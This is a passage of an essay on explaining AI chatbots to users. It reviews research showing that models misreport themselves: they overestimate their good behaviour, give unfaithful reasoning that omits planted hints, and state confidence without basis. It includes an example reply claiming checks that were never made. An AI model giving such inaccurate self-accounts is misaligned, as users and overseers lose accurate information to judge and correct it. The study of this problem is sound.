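The later training pushes the model towards words that lead to highly rated answers. The model still computes the next fragment, but "what usually comes next" no longer describes the result very well.

Tools matter even more. Lin cites GeneGPT, which let a language model query official genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A model with tools still predicts text, but some of that text is a database query, which the program around the model runs before returning the result to the model. So a chatbot that "just predicts words" may also have looked up the answer, and two of the survey's four options are then partly right.

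Predicting a word well can also take a lot of information. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets non-experts see and change the numbers a model computes internally. Given the words "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". The user can then take the numbers the model computed at the word "Tower" in a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower and put them into the Colosseum sentence. The model now predicts "Paris", although the prompt hasn't changed. Its prediction therefore depended on information it had computed about the landmark, as well as on which words tend to follow "in the city of".

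"Guessing" is the most misleading word in the survey's answer. It makes a language model sound like the word suggestions on a phone keyboard, but the best models in METR's tests can often do a day's programming. Lin also cites PaperQA2, an LLM system that finds and reads scientific papers. It answered research questions correctly 85% of the time, compared with 74% for experts with PhDs who had internet access and up to a week.

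The description also can't help the man with the verapamil decide which answer to trust, because it is equally true of the 2023 ChatGPT that got his two drugs wrong and of a current model that would probably get them right. It is a reasonable way to correct the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, but it gives users little idea of how often the chatbot is right.

### Does explaining the mechanism change what people do?

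*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with American adults who had no special knowledge of computing. The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same introduction, conclusion and narrator. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

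In the first experiment, in November 2024, the researchers showed 470 people one of the videos or none, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking and knowing (5.00 against 4.47) and for capacities the researchers labelled emotional, which included self-awareness and free will (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily capacities such as feeling tired, which nearly everyone rated close to 1. The machine and tool videos didn't noticeably change these ratings.

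People who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in the model but trusted LLMs' answers less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). Plainly describing a model as a useful tool can also raise trust, which a company may overlook if it worries only about human-like language.

The second experiment, in August 2025, tested reliance. Chen and colleagues assigned 604 new people to watch the same videos or none, then gave each of them eight difficult factual questions with answers from Theta, the fictional model from the earlier study of explanations and links. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving is banned there. Some of the correct answers contradicted themselves, and some of the wrong ones were coherent.

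Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video, which explained the mechanism, made viewers somewhat more alert to answers that contradicted themselves. They followed such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants, and consistent answers 87% of the time, compared with 85%. But the explanation can't have helped them identify coherent answers that were false, which are the dangerous ones for someone asking about medicines.

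The mechanism is also hard to teach. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an existing interactive lesson, among 61 non-experts and couldn't tell whether either taught more. Transformer Explainer had done better than blog posts and videos in an earlier study. But the PatchLens team also cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. Scores on language models fell in every group in that experiment, including the one that had no lesson. A better lesson may still be possible, but these results make it unlikely that a company can teach the mechanism in the ten seconds a user might spend on a notice, so the notice needs a simpler account.

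### When a simple account is accurate enough

Every simple account of a chatbot leaves something out, but an account is accurate enough for a decision if it leads the user to no false conclusion that matters to that decision. To test this, a company would ask people what they conclude from the account, identify the false conclusions, and check whether any would change what people do. Some false beliefs are harmless. The user in the earlier arithmetic, for example, misjudged the error rate but would have checked the answer either way.

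**"It looks things up."** The man would conclude that his answer came from a source. If web search is off, that is false, and believing it could stop him from calling the pharmacist. If search is on, he may conclude that the answer matches the source, as CNTI's interviewees did, though it may not. For a product that searches every time, it is accurate enough to say, "It looks things up and then writes its own answer, which may differ from what it found."

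A user who is told that an AI system "predicts words" would rightly conclude that a fluent answer can be false. But if the system warns him against taking two drugs together, he might also conclude that the warning is worthless and take them anyway. The same explanation is fine for someone who wants help naming a cat, because nothing she does would depend on that mistake.

**"It understands you."** This is partly true. If a man types "can I take the covid pill with my heart tablets", the model will probably work out what he means. But people expect someone who understands them to notice what they have left out. In the Oxford study of medical chatbots, people often left symptoms out of their first message. If the man believes the chatbot understands his situation, he has less reason to mention his third medicine, so this account fails for the decision where it matters most. An adequate account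 would be "It can usually work out what you mean, but it has only the information you have given it."

The criterion has three weaknesses. First, almost any sentence will lead somebody to a false conclusion, so a company has to go by what many reasonable users conclude, as with materiality, and be stricter where a mistake could injure someone. Second, the criterion permits useful falsehoods. If a pharmacy falsely told customers that its chatbot's drug information was a year old, more of them might sensibly call the pharmacist, but they would carry the false belief into other decisions, where it could do harm. The account therefore has to be true, even if incomplete, so that users who later learn more don't have to unlearn any of it. Third, "it is a type of software" meets the criterion but is uninformative, so a company can use the criterion to reject a bad account but not to choose which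 facts to include.

With these repairs, the pharmacy might describe its chatbot like this, if the details were true of its product:

> This chatbot writes each answer itself and can get facts wrong. For some questions, it searches the web and shows you links. The answer may not match the linked pages, so it is best to open them before you act. Its record of your medicines includes only those you have typed in.

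The pharmacy could then test the description on a few hundred customers with questions such as "This answer has no links. Did the chatbot look anything up?" and "This answer links to the official label. Could the label say the opposite?" Anyone who answers both correctly understands enough about how the chatbot works to use it, even without knowing what a token is.

### What European law counts as an explanation

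European data protection law already involves a similar choice between a complete account and a usable one. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain fully automated decisions about them. In an Austrian case that tested this phrase, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor credit rating, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law. Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the rating automatically. A court in Vienna thought the customer should receive, among other things, the data behind the score and the mathematical formula.

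In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company using automated credit assessment must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form (quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person has to be able to see which data the system used and how far different data would have changed the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

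Suppose a company starts everyone at 600 points, takes off 40 for each late payment, adds 5 for each year at the same address, and refuses anyone below 570. A customer with two late payments and three years at her address scores 535. The useful explanation is "We refused you because of two late payments. With one, you would have passed." If one of those payments was somebody else's, she now knows to dispute it, since correcting the error would raise her score to 575. She could work this out from the formula because it has only two inputs. With 300 inputs she couldn't, so giving her the whole formula wouldn't help her act on the decision.

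An LLM takes this to an extreme. A provider could hand over all the billions of numbers that make up a model, and nobody could read off from them why it answered as it did. (Trade secrets are no reason for silence either. If a company claims them, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests involved.)

The man with the verapamil probably has no right to such an explanation, because the chatbot only advises him and he makes the decision. But an explanation that met the Court's standard would help him more than a lesson on word prediction. His app could display this message: "This answer used the two medicines you typed and the Paxlovid label. It did not use your prescription records, and other medicines could change it." The program around the model records what it passes to the model, so it can produce this message without relying on the model to report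 what it used.

### Feelings and consciousness

A woman who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may want to know whether it enjoys the conversations. What she believes could affect whether she stays up late to keep it company or feels able to cancel the subscription. Nobody can give her a simple answer that is known to be true.

Experts disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, largely because they disagree about what makes anything conscious. Some think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, in which case the right program might be conscious. Others think consciousness requires a living body. Talking to a chatbot won't settle the question, because it has learned from many human descriptions of feelings and could write convincingly about sadness whether or not it felt any.

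Companies therefore claim too much if they let a chatbot state as fact that it loves its users, and they have an obvious commercial reason to do so. Flatly denying that chatbots are conscious also claims too much. Lin writes that LLMs do not possess phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience, noting that they lack a body, lasting learning from what happens to them, and a stable internal state. LLMs do lack these things, but that rules out consciousness only if consciousness requires them, and experts disagree about whether it does. Lin's conclusion is more careful, and leaves open whether LLMs genuinely understand, have agency or deserve moral consideration.

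"It has no feelings" would probably lead most users to sensible decisions, so it does fairly well on the first half of the criterion. It fails the requirement that an account be true as far as it goes, because the company doesn't know that the system has no feelings. "Experts disagree" is accurate, but a reader could take it to mean that the odds are about even, which disagreement alone doesn't show.

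Much of what the woman needs to know doesn't depend on the answer. If her companion writes "I've been thinking about you all day", the company can check that. An ordinary chatbot's model runs only when it has text to process, so unless the product also runs tasks in the background, it did nothing concerning her between yesterday's last message and today's first. The sentence is then false on any theory of consciousness. A company could tell her so, again provided that the details fit its product:

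> This is a computer program. Nobody knows for certain whether programs like it can feel anything, and what it writes about its feelings is not good evidence either way. It does nothing between your messages, and it will not alert anyone if you stop replying.

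## Whether an AI system can describe itself accurately

The man with the verapamil also asked the chatbot how sure it was of its answer. This is a sensible question to ask a person, such as a pharmacist, who knows more about the limits of her knowledge than her customer does and can reply, "I'd want to look that one up." A chatbot will reply just as fluently, but the confidence it states may have little to do with how likely its answer is to be right.

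### Where a model's statements about itself come from

A self-report is a model's own answer to a question about its behaviour, abilities or reasons. It can draw on at least four things:

| Source | Example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Training text about AI in general | "Like other AI models, I sometimes invent references" | This model differs from the ones people wrote about |
| Training on how to present itself | "I always tell you when I'm unsure" | The company taught the sentence but not the behaviour |
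| Text in front of it, such as the system prompt or a document | "I can search the web" | The text is wrong or out of date |
| Its own internal state | "This one is closer to a guess" | The words have no connection to the state |

A model can describe itself accurately without having examined itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developer trained it to. Lindsey calls such a statement accurate but ungrounded, since it doesn't depend on the model's internal structure.

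A chatbot can answer many of a user's questions about it without access to its own internal state. If the system prompt correctly lists web search among its tools, for example, the chatbot can rely on that list to tell the user that it can search. Access to its internal state would matter for facts that nobody has written down, such as whether a particular answer was a guess.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowing something about yourself without having to observe your own behaviour, as anyone else would. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing whether you are hungry. Privileged access is difficult to test for in a model because models are good at working things out from clues. In one experiment the paper describes, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words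 is. Later work found that the sentence contained clues any reader could have used, so the model need not have introspected to get the answer right.

### What models predict about their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the predictions with what the models actually did. Their nine tests included accuracy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules. In one test, a model answered exam questions, and the user then insisted on a different answer. The researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject.

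Suppose a model gives in on 40% of law questions, 20% of chemistry questions and 5% of mathematics questions. If it could describe itself accurately, it would predict that it gives in more often on law than on mathematics. Blandfort and Pawar scored such predictions with a correlation, which is +1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that made the same prediction for every subject also scored 0.

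The study tested six small and mid-sized models and three stronger ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each stronger model ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

| What the model had to go on | Its prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 for its prediction about AI agents in general |
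| Its own measured rates in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 for a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same rates |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 for its prediction about AI agents in general |

A model given only a description could barely predict where it would behave worse. Giving it the exact questions helped, but helped about as much when researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself (the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance). The average of other models' answers about themselves, at +0.35, predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answer did.

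The middle row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that models know themselves. An outside analyst did better than the model when both read the same record, by a margin that is probably not due to chance. The model should have had an advantage, because it had the record plus whatever it knows from the inside.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from their training text how AI assistants tend to behave, and describe that when asked about their own behaviour. Nothing in the usual training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Another possible explanation is that models are so alike that there is little individual behaviour to know. That is nearly true for accuracy, since most models do worse on the same subjects, but not for the airline test, where the researchers estimate that most of the measurable variation was specific to the model.

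The accuracy test comes closest to the man's question. When models predicted their own accuracy from descriptions of the subjects, their predictions had a correlation of +0.06 with the results. Seeing the questions raised the correlation to +0.43, but the average measured accuracy of the other models was a much better predictor, at +0.83. A company that hasn't tested its own chatbot on medicines would therefore learn more about the chatbot's weak spots from published results for similar models than by asking it. These correlations show only how well a model can predict which subjects it does worse on, so a model could rank every subject correctly and still be far off about how often it is wrong.

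The models predicted better behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and on the accuracy test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores. In a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, their predictions for themselves were 42 points below their actual rates. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would give in to an insistent user 0% of the time in every subject.

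Suppose a man asks Sarah, a pharmacy chain's chatbot, whether it would ever push the chain's own products. If it answers "I would never do that," he should not be reassured. He would get a slightly more honest answer by asking what chatbots on pharmacy websites generally do.

Each test in the study compared between 7 and 33 situations, so the individual correlations are rough. The models may also have recognised some of the tests and behaved better than usual. The stronger models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a small improvement, and more capable models have come out since.

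### Whether a change would change the answer

People often ask a chatbot "what if" questions about itself, such as "Would you say the same if I were 80?" *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can answer such questions correctly. One of its examples is a school arithmetic problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623.

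The researchers then added a misleading note to the problem: "(In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb.)" With the note, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. But when the researchers showed each model the two versions and asked whether its answer would differ, both models answered no. GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "still use the relationship" stated in the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 also answered no, correctly, since it changed its answer in only three attempts.

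GPT-5.5 and Gemini described what a careful solver would do. That description did not match what they did, though it happened to match what Claude did. This fits the idea that models asked about themselves describe how a good AI assistant would behave.

A raw score on such questions can mislead. A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change", without any self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill as the model's score minus that of a simple rule based only on the overall pattern, such as always giving the most common answer. The model above would have a skill of 0.01 if it scored 96%. If its answer changed in half of the cases and it predicted 70% of them correctly, its skill would be 0.20.

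DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of 18 models across nine kinds of question, at 0.147, which is modest but above zero. The scale makes the models look worse than they are, because where the simple rule is already right 95% of the time, even perfect self-knowledge could add only 0.05.

Some individual mistakes were large. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would use certain built-in functions at 92%, but only one of its five attempts did. On another question, it gave itself a 60% chance of choosing the answer the test counted as correct. The researchers had shown it that answer, but it still chose a different one all five times.

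Training can make a model's self-reports more accurate to some extent. Zeng and colleagues trained three open models on questions generated from roughly 100 datasets, rewarding each model when its self-report matched what it had done. All three improved on average, and training on one kind of question often improved performance on others. But a model trained this way may be learning how models behave rather than how to examine itself. When Qwen and Llama were both trained to predict Llama's behaviour, Qwen predicted it better than Llama did. In one other pairing, however, each model predicted itself better.

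*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for behaviour found in ordinary conversations. Google's Gemma 3, for example, explained a line of code wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake nearly vanished, so the names had caused it. Training on thousands of such experiments made models better at predicting which edits would change their behaviour. But a second model trained on the same data predicted these changes just as well, so the researchers found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They also trained models to explain their behaviour in words, but some explanations misled capable readers with specific claims that were often wrong.

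Training can also make a model's description of itself out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it.

The user does not have to ask a "what if" question. To find out whether the answer would change if he also took a statin, the man can open a new chat and ask the original question with the statin included.

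### Whether a model can look inside itself

Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their own internal states. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about short replies they had not yet given, such as "What would be the second character of your output?" Before being trained for this task, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own replies, and trained GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. Llama predicted its own replies more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. If both had relied only on the training data, GPT-4o should have done at least as well.

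The advantage was limited to simple tasks and didn't extend to long replies such as stories. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why this kind of self-knowledge wouldn't help with their own tests. When a model computes a reply, the second character is a product of that computation, so training can teach the model to report it. A rate such as "wrong in 3% of answers about medicines" is a fact about thousands of separate computations, and none of them contains it. A pharmacist can't find her error rate by introspection either, because someone has to count the errors.

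Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested introspection by changing the numbers that a model computes internally. He recorded these numbers while the model read text in capital letters and subtracted those for ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's internal numbers while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept. With the most favourable settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. They almost never reported a thought when none had been injected, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

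The reports were sometimes real, but Lindsey stresses that failures "remain the norm" and that a model may invent the rest of its description. The low success rate may be partly due to how companies train their models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%.

It is less clear what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third condition, which used an unusual prompt to push the model towards a concept without tampering with its internal numbers. Four open models often reported tampering anyway, so they may have noticed only that something was odd. The researchers couldn't run this check on the Claude models that Lindsey used. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise found that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying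 it.

A model may also pass such a test with very little ability to examine itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave an open model nine sentences, altered its internal processing of one, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple statistical classifier could identify the altered sentence from the model's internal numbers 99.1% of the time, and could do better than chance even before the model was trained. The alteration left an obvious trace, so detecting it doesn't show that the model can inspect the rest of its computation. When the researchers made the alteration a few steps later in the processing, the model's score fell to 37.7%.

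*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from its own tests that the strongest models have privileged access to how they will behave, although the skill doesn't carry over easily from one model or task to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed, which seems fair. Models probably have some narrow access to their own states, and that access may grow, but none of these experiments shows that a model can tell when its answer about two medicines is wrong.

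*AwarenessBench* (2026), by Li, Xu and colleagues, compared 18 models from 2025 or earlier with 36 engineers, doctoral students and school pupils. It tested, among other things, whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether it knew which problems it could solve. The best model did about as well as the people overall, but most models fell well short in the two categories that involve judging one's own thinking and knowledge.

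### What a number from 0 to 9 measures

If a user asks a companion chatbot how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9, it will usually give a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what such numbers measure in eight fairly small open models.

For each model, researchers built four internal gauges that used its computation to measure how happy, interested, focused or impulsive its current state was. These words referred to patterns in the model's numbers, and the researchers took no position on whether it feels anything. They checked the gauges by pushing the model's state in one direction and having another model judge whether the replies changed to match, for example by becoming happier. Then they asked for ratings at every turn of 100 conversations per model.

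Asking the system for a rating changed the gauge reading considerably, and so did a neutral question about the length of its last reply. The user wanted to know about the system's state before the question, but the rating matched the state after it much better. Even where the rating and the gauge clearly moved together, the reading before the question explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 14% for the reading after it.

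The ratings carried some information, since pushing the model's state along a gauge moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But the rating followed its own gauge more closely than any other in only 9 of the 32 cases, so a "happiness" score might depend more on how interested the model was. The models' scores for their own state were also related to their scores for the user's.

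Martorell and Bianchi found little sign that larger models did better, but their largest had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models probably have. They also didn't test confidence ratings. Still, their results give a company reason not to treat a number as a measurement merely because the model produced it on request.

### Whether the stated reasoning explains the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. If a user reads that a chatbot considered his blood pressure, then how the liver breaks down verapamil, and decided on a warning, he will naturally assume these steps led to the warning.

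Researchers test whether a model describes its reasoning accurately by planting a hint in the question, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and an accurate account would mention the hint. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models that used a hint acknowledged it in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. The overview also cites classic psychology experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes.

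*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three models trained specifically to reason were much more likely than ordinary models to give a faithful account, although the study used only one kind of hint. The paper also warns that reasoning can look faithful while leaving out a factor that mattered. For example, Sarah's reasoning might correctly mention the man's blood pressure but omit the instruction to recommend the chain's own brand.

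Whether the written steps affect the answer also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, as in a long calculation. In other cases, the model has already reached an answer and keeps writing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing steps to see whether the answer changed. Most models' answers barely depended on the steps. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was among the best. Removing a step changed its answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical exam questions. Perhaps those questions depend more on recalling a fact than on working something out. If so, the reasoning explains least on questions like whether two drugs interact. Stronger models have since replaced o4-mini, so the exact figures may not hold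 for current models.

Reasoning written while solving a problem can still be better evidence than a prediction made in advance. In the arithmetic example, GPT-5.5 predicted that it would ignore the misleading note. But when it solved the problem, it wrote in its displayed reasoning that the recorded weight seemed to override the calculation, so readers could see why it answered 622.

### What developers tell their models to say

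Companies write rules for how their models should talk about themselves. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, a document on how its models should think and behave, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence, and wants the reasoning they show to reflect what really drives their behaviour. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty in ordinary words by default and to give a percentage if the user asks for one.

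OpenAI tells its models not to claim confidently that they have or lack subjective experience. Anthropic writes that it does not treat its model's statements about being conscious as evidence, because the model learned to make them from training text that includes Anthropic's constitution.

These are good rules, but a company can't make a model's self-reports accurate by telling it to be accurate. If the man wants a percentage, a model that follows OpenAI's rule will give him one, even if it has no basis for the number. A model trained on a document that describes it as honest about its limits will probably describe itself that way even if the training only partly worked. Anthropic's reason for discounting what its model says about consciousness applies equally to what the model says about its own reliability, though a company can check claims about reliability by testing the model.

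### Replies that rest on records

Blandfort and Pawar point out that a system could describe itself accurately without introspection if it could look up a record of its measured behaviour. The record has to cover what the user is asking about, because the models in their study got only a little better at predicting their behaviour when they saw their results from other situations. If no test covers the question, the system should reply that nobody has tested that.

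The best basis for a reply depends on what the user asks:

| The user asks | What the reply should rest on |
|---|---|
| "How often are you wrong about this?" | Test results for this task and this version, with the date |
| "What did you use for this answer?" | The log kept by the program around the model |
| "Would you say the same if I were 80?" | A fresh answer to the question with the new age in it |
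| "Has anyone told you to recommend your own products?" | A purpose notice written by the company |
| "Why did you say that?" | The source it used, with a warning that its account of its reasoning may be incomplete |
| "Do you enjoy talking to me?" | Nothing reliable exists, and the reply should admit it |

Suppose Sarah has warned the man not to take verapamil and Paxlovid together, and he asks, "How sure are you?" A chatbot that relies on its training might reply:

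> I'm about 95% sure. I've checked this carefully against current medical knowledge, and I would tell you if I had any doubts.

Each part of the chatbot's statement could be false. The 95% figure isn't based on any test. If web search was off, the chatbot hasn't checked anything. "I would tell you if I had any doubts" is a prediction about its own behaviour, and models tend to overestimate how well they will behave.

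If the pharmacy had put its test results in the system prompt, the chatbot could give a better reply. The figures here are the invented ones from the pharmacy's notice:

> I can't reliably estimate how likely this answer is to be correct. In the pharmacy's test in November 2026, about 20 of every 100 warnings I gave about pairs of medicines were unnecessary, and I can't tell whether this is one of them. I based this warning on the official Paxlovid label, linked above, and I only know about the two medicines you typed. I recommend calling the pharmacist before you take Paxlovid, and not stopping your verapamil in the meantime.

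This reply sounds less confident than the other one, but it is more useful to the man. He learns that the warning is more likely right than wrong, that he can check it against the label, and that he should mention any other medicines. He also learns what the chatbot cannot determine about itself. The test figure comes from the pharmacy and the statement about the label comes from the program's log, so an inspector could check both. The pharmacy would still have to verify that the chatbot quotes its record correctly, for example by asking it "How sure are you?" after each of a few hundred different answers.

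Some users will want a number for their own case, and the pharmacy could provide one by testing the chatbot's stated confidence along with its answers. Suppose the chatbot gave 400 test answers a confidence of 95%, and 340 of them were right. That is 85%, so the program around the model could replace "95%" with "about 85 of 100 answers like this were right in our test". The pharmacy would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, because the new model's "95%" answers might be right at a quite different rate.

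## Whether telling users is enough

Suppose the pharmacy's notices are accurate, the pharmacy has tested them on a few hundred customers, and Sarah quotes the test results to anyone who asks how sure it is. A customer who scrolls past all of this and takes two tablets that are unsafe together is no better off than if the pharmacy had written nothing.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think this is what usually happens. Summarising the book they wrote together, Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Their argument runs roughly like this:

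1. People don't read most of what companies and doctors have to tell them.
2. Those who do read seldom understand it well enough to decide better.
3. Attention is limited, so each new disclosure takes some away from the others.
4. Disclosure rules are cheap and offend almost nobody, so lawmakers pass them in place of rules that would protect people.
5. Requiring disclosure therefore usually fails, and it can leave people worse off.

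There is good evidence that people don't read licence agreements. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

But a disclosure can help people who never read it, if it embarrasses the company. Since 2006, American food companies have had to print the amount of trans fat on their labels, and many changed their recipes. Shangguan and colleagues pooled studies of food labelling in 2019 and found that labelling cut the trans fat in products by about 64%, while shoppers' own calorie intake fell by only about 7%. Some cities were also banning trans fat in restaurants, so the bans may explain part of the drop in trans fat. A pharmacy that had to publish how often Sarah's "safe" answers are wrong would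 likewise have a reason to improve Sarah before publishing.

Economists have long argued that a minority of careful shoppers can discipline sellers on everyone's behalf, but one or two careful shoppers in a thousand are probably too few. Journalists and researchers can discipline sellers instead, as Christakis did by comparing the privacy policies of five chatbots. They want the test conditions and full results, which would overwhelm an ordinary customer, so a company needs to publish a detailed document as well as a short notice.

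The evidence that simple disclosures work is weaker than it used to look. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by 20%, a result that defenders of disclosure often cited. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that the fall can't be attributed to the grades. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, and admissions fell just as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

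Ben-Shahar also tested simplification in an experiment with Adam Chilton, published in 2016. Simpler privacy notices had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to reveal. The table of benefits and harms for two heartburn drugs, by contrast, more than doubled the share of people who chose the better one. One likely reason is that the table's readers could choose between two drugs and had a number showing which was better, whereas someone reading a privacy notice often has no better option to switch to.

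Users do seem to have limited attention for disclosures. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website they visited would take an American 201 hours a year. This is a reason to choose disclosures carefully and to remove an old one when adding a new one, and "AI can make mistakes" would be a good one to remove first.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it displaces real protection, and this is partly true. An identity notice lets a legislature say it has acted on chatbots without deciding what they may do. But lawmakers can require both disclosure and protection. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to have a notice and a protocol for users who mention suicide. The trans fat label didn't prevent stricter rules either, since the US government decided in 2015 to remove most artificial trans fat from food.

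In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to mandated disclosure but offer no general replacement. They want policymakers to ask which problems need regulation at all, and then what kind would help. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* accuses them of overreaching by ignoring many cases where disclosure seems to work. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, argues that the best design for disclosure is still an open question. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is strongest against a long document that is the user's only protection, and much weaker against one line about wrong "safe" answers, shown to a customer who is deciding whether to call.

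### What a user can waive

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a waiver of particular duties. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient who consents waives that duty for one operation. The surgeon's other duties, such as operating competently, stay in place. The patient therefore needs enough information to know what she is waiving. She doesn't need to know everything about the operation, and nobody could tell her everything, because any description leaves something out.

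Manson and O'Neill also object to treating information as a substance that a doctor transfers to a patient. In their view, telling someone something is an act of communication, which fails if the listener can't follow what is said, has no use for it, or can't judge whether to believe it. A company could therefore publish 40 accurate pages about its AI system without informing anybody.

When the man with the verapamil connects his medical records to a chatbot, he waives the company's duty to stay out of them, but only for a certain purpose. He needs to know which records the company will read, what it will do with them, and how to withdraw his permission.

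When a user reads an AI system's answer about his medication, the company that runs the system does nothing to him that needs his permission. Reading the error rate helps him judge the answer, but it doesn't release the company from its duty of care. Many terms of service obscure this by having users "accept" that answers may be wrong. Manson and O'Neill's account of informed consent doesn't settle how much he needs to know before relying on an answer.

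### Repeating a notice

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Doctors do this with the alerts that should catch drug interactions, such as the one between verapamil and Paxlovid. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often sensible, but doctors who get used to ignoring alerts can also ignore an important one.

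People habituate to warnings quickly. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings, and activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing. In a three-week experiment on people's phones by several of the same researchers (Vance and colleagues, 2018), people heeded warnings about app permissions less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings changed in appearance. Attention also partly recovered overnight.

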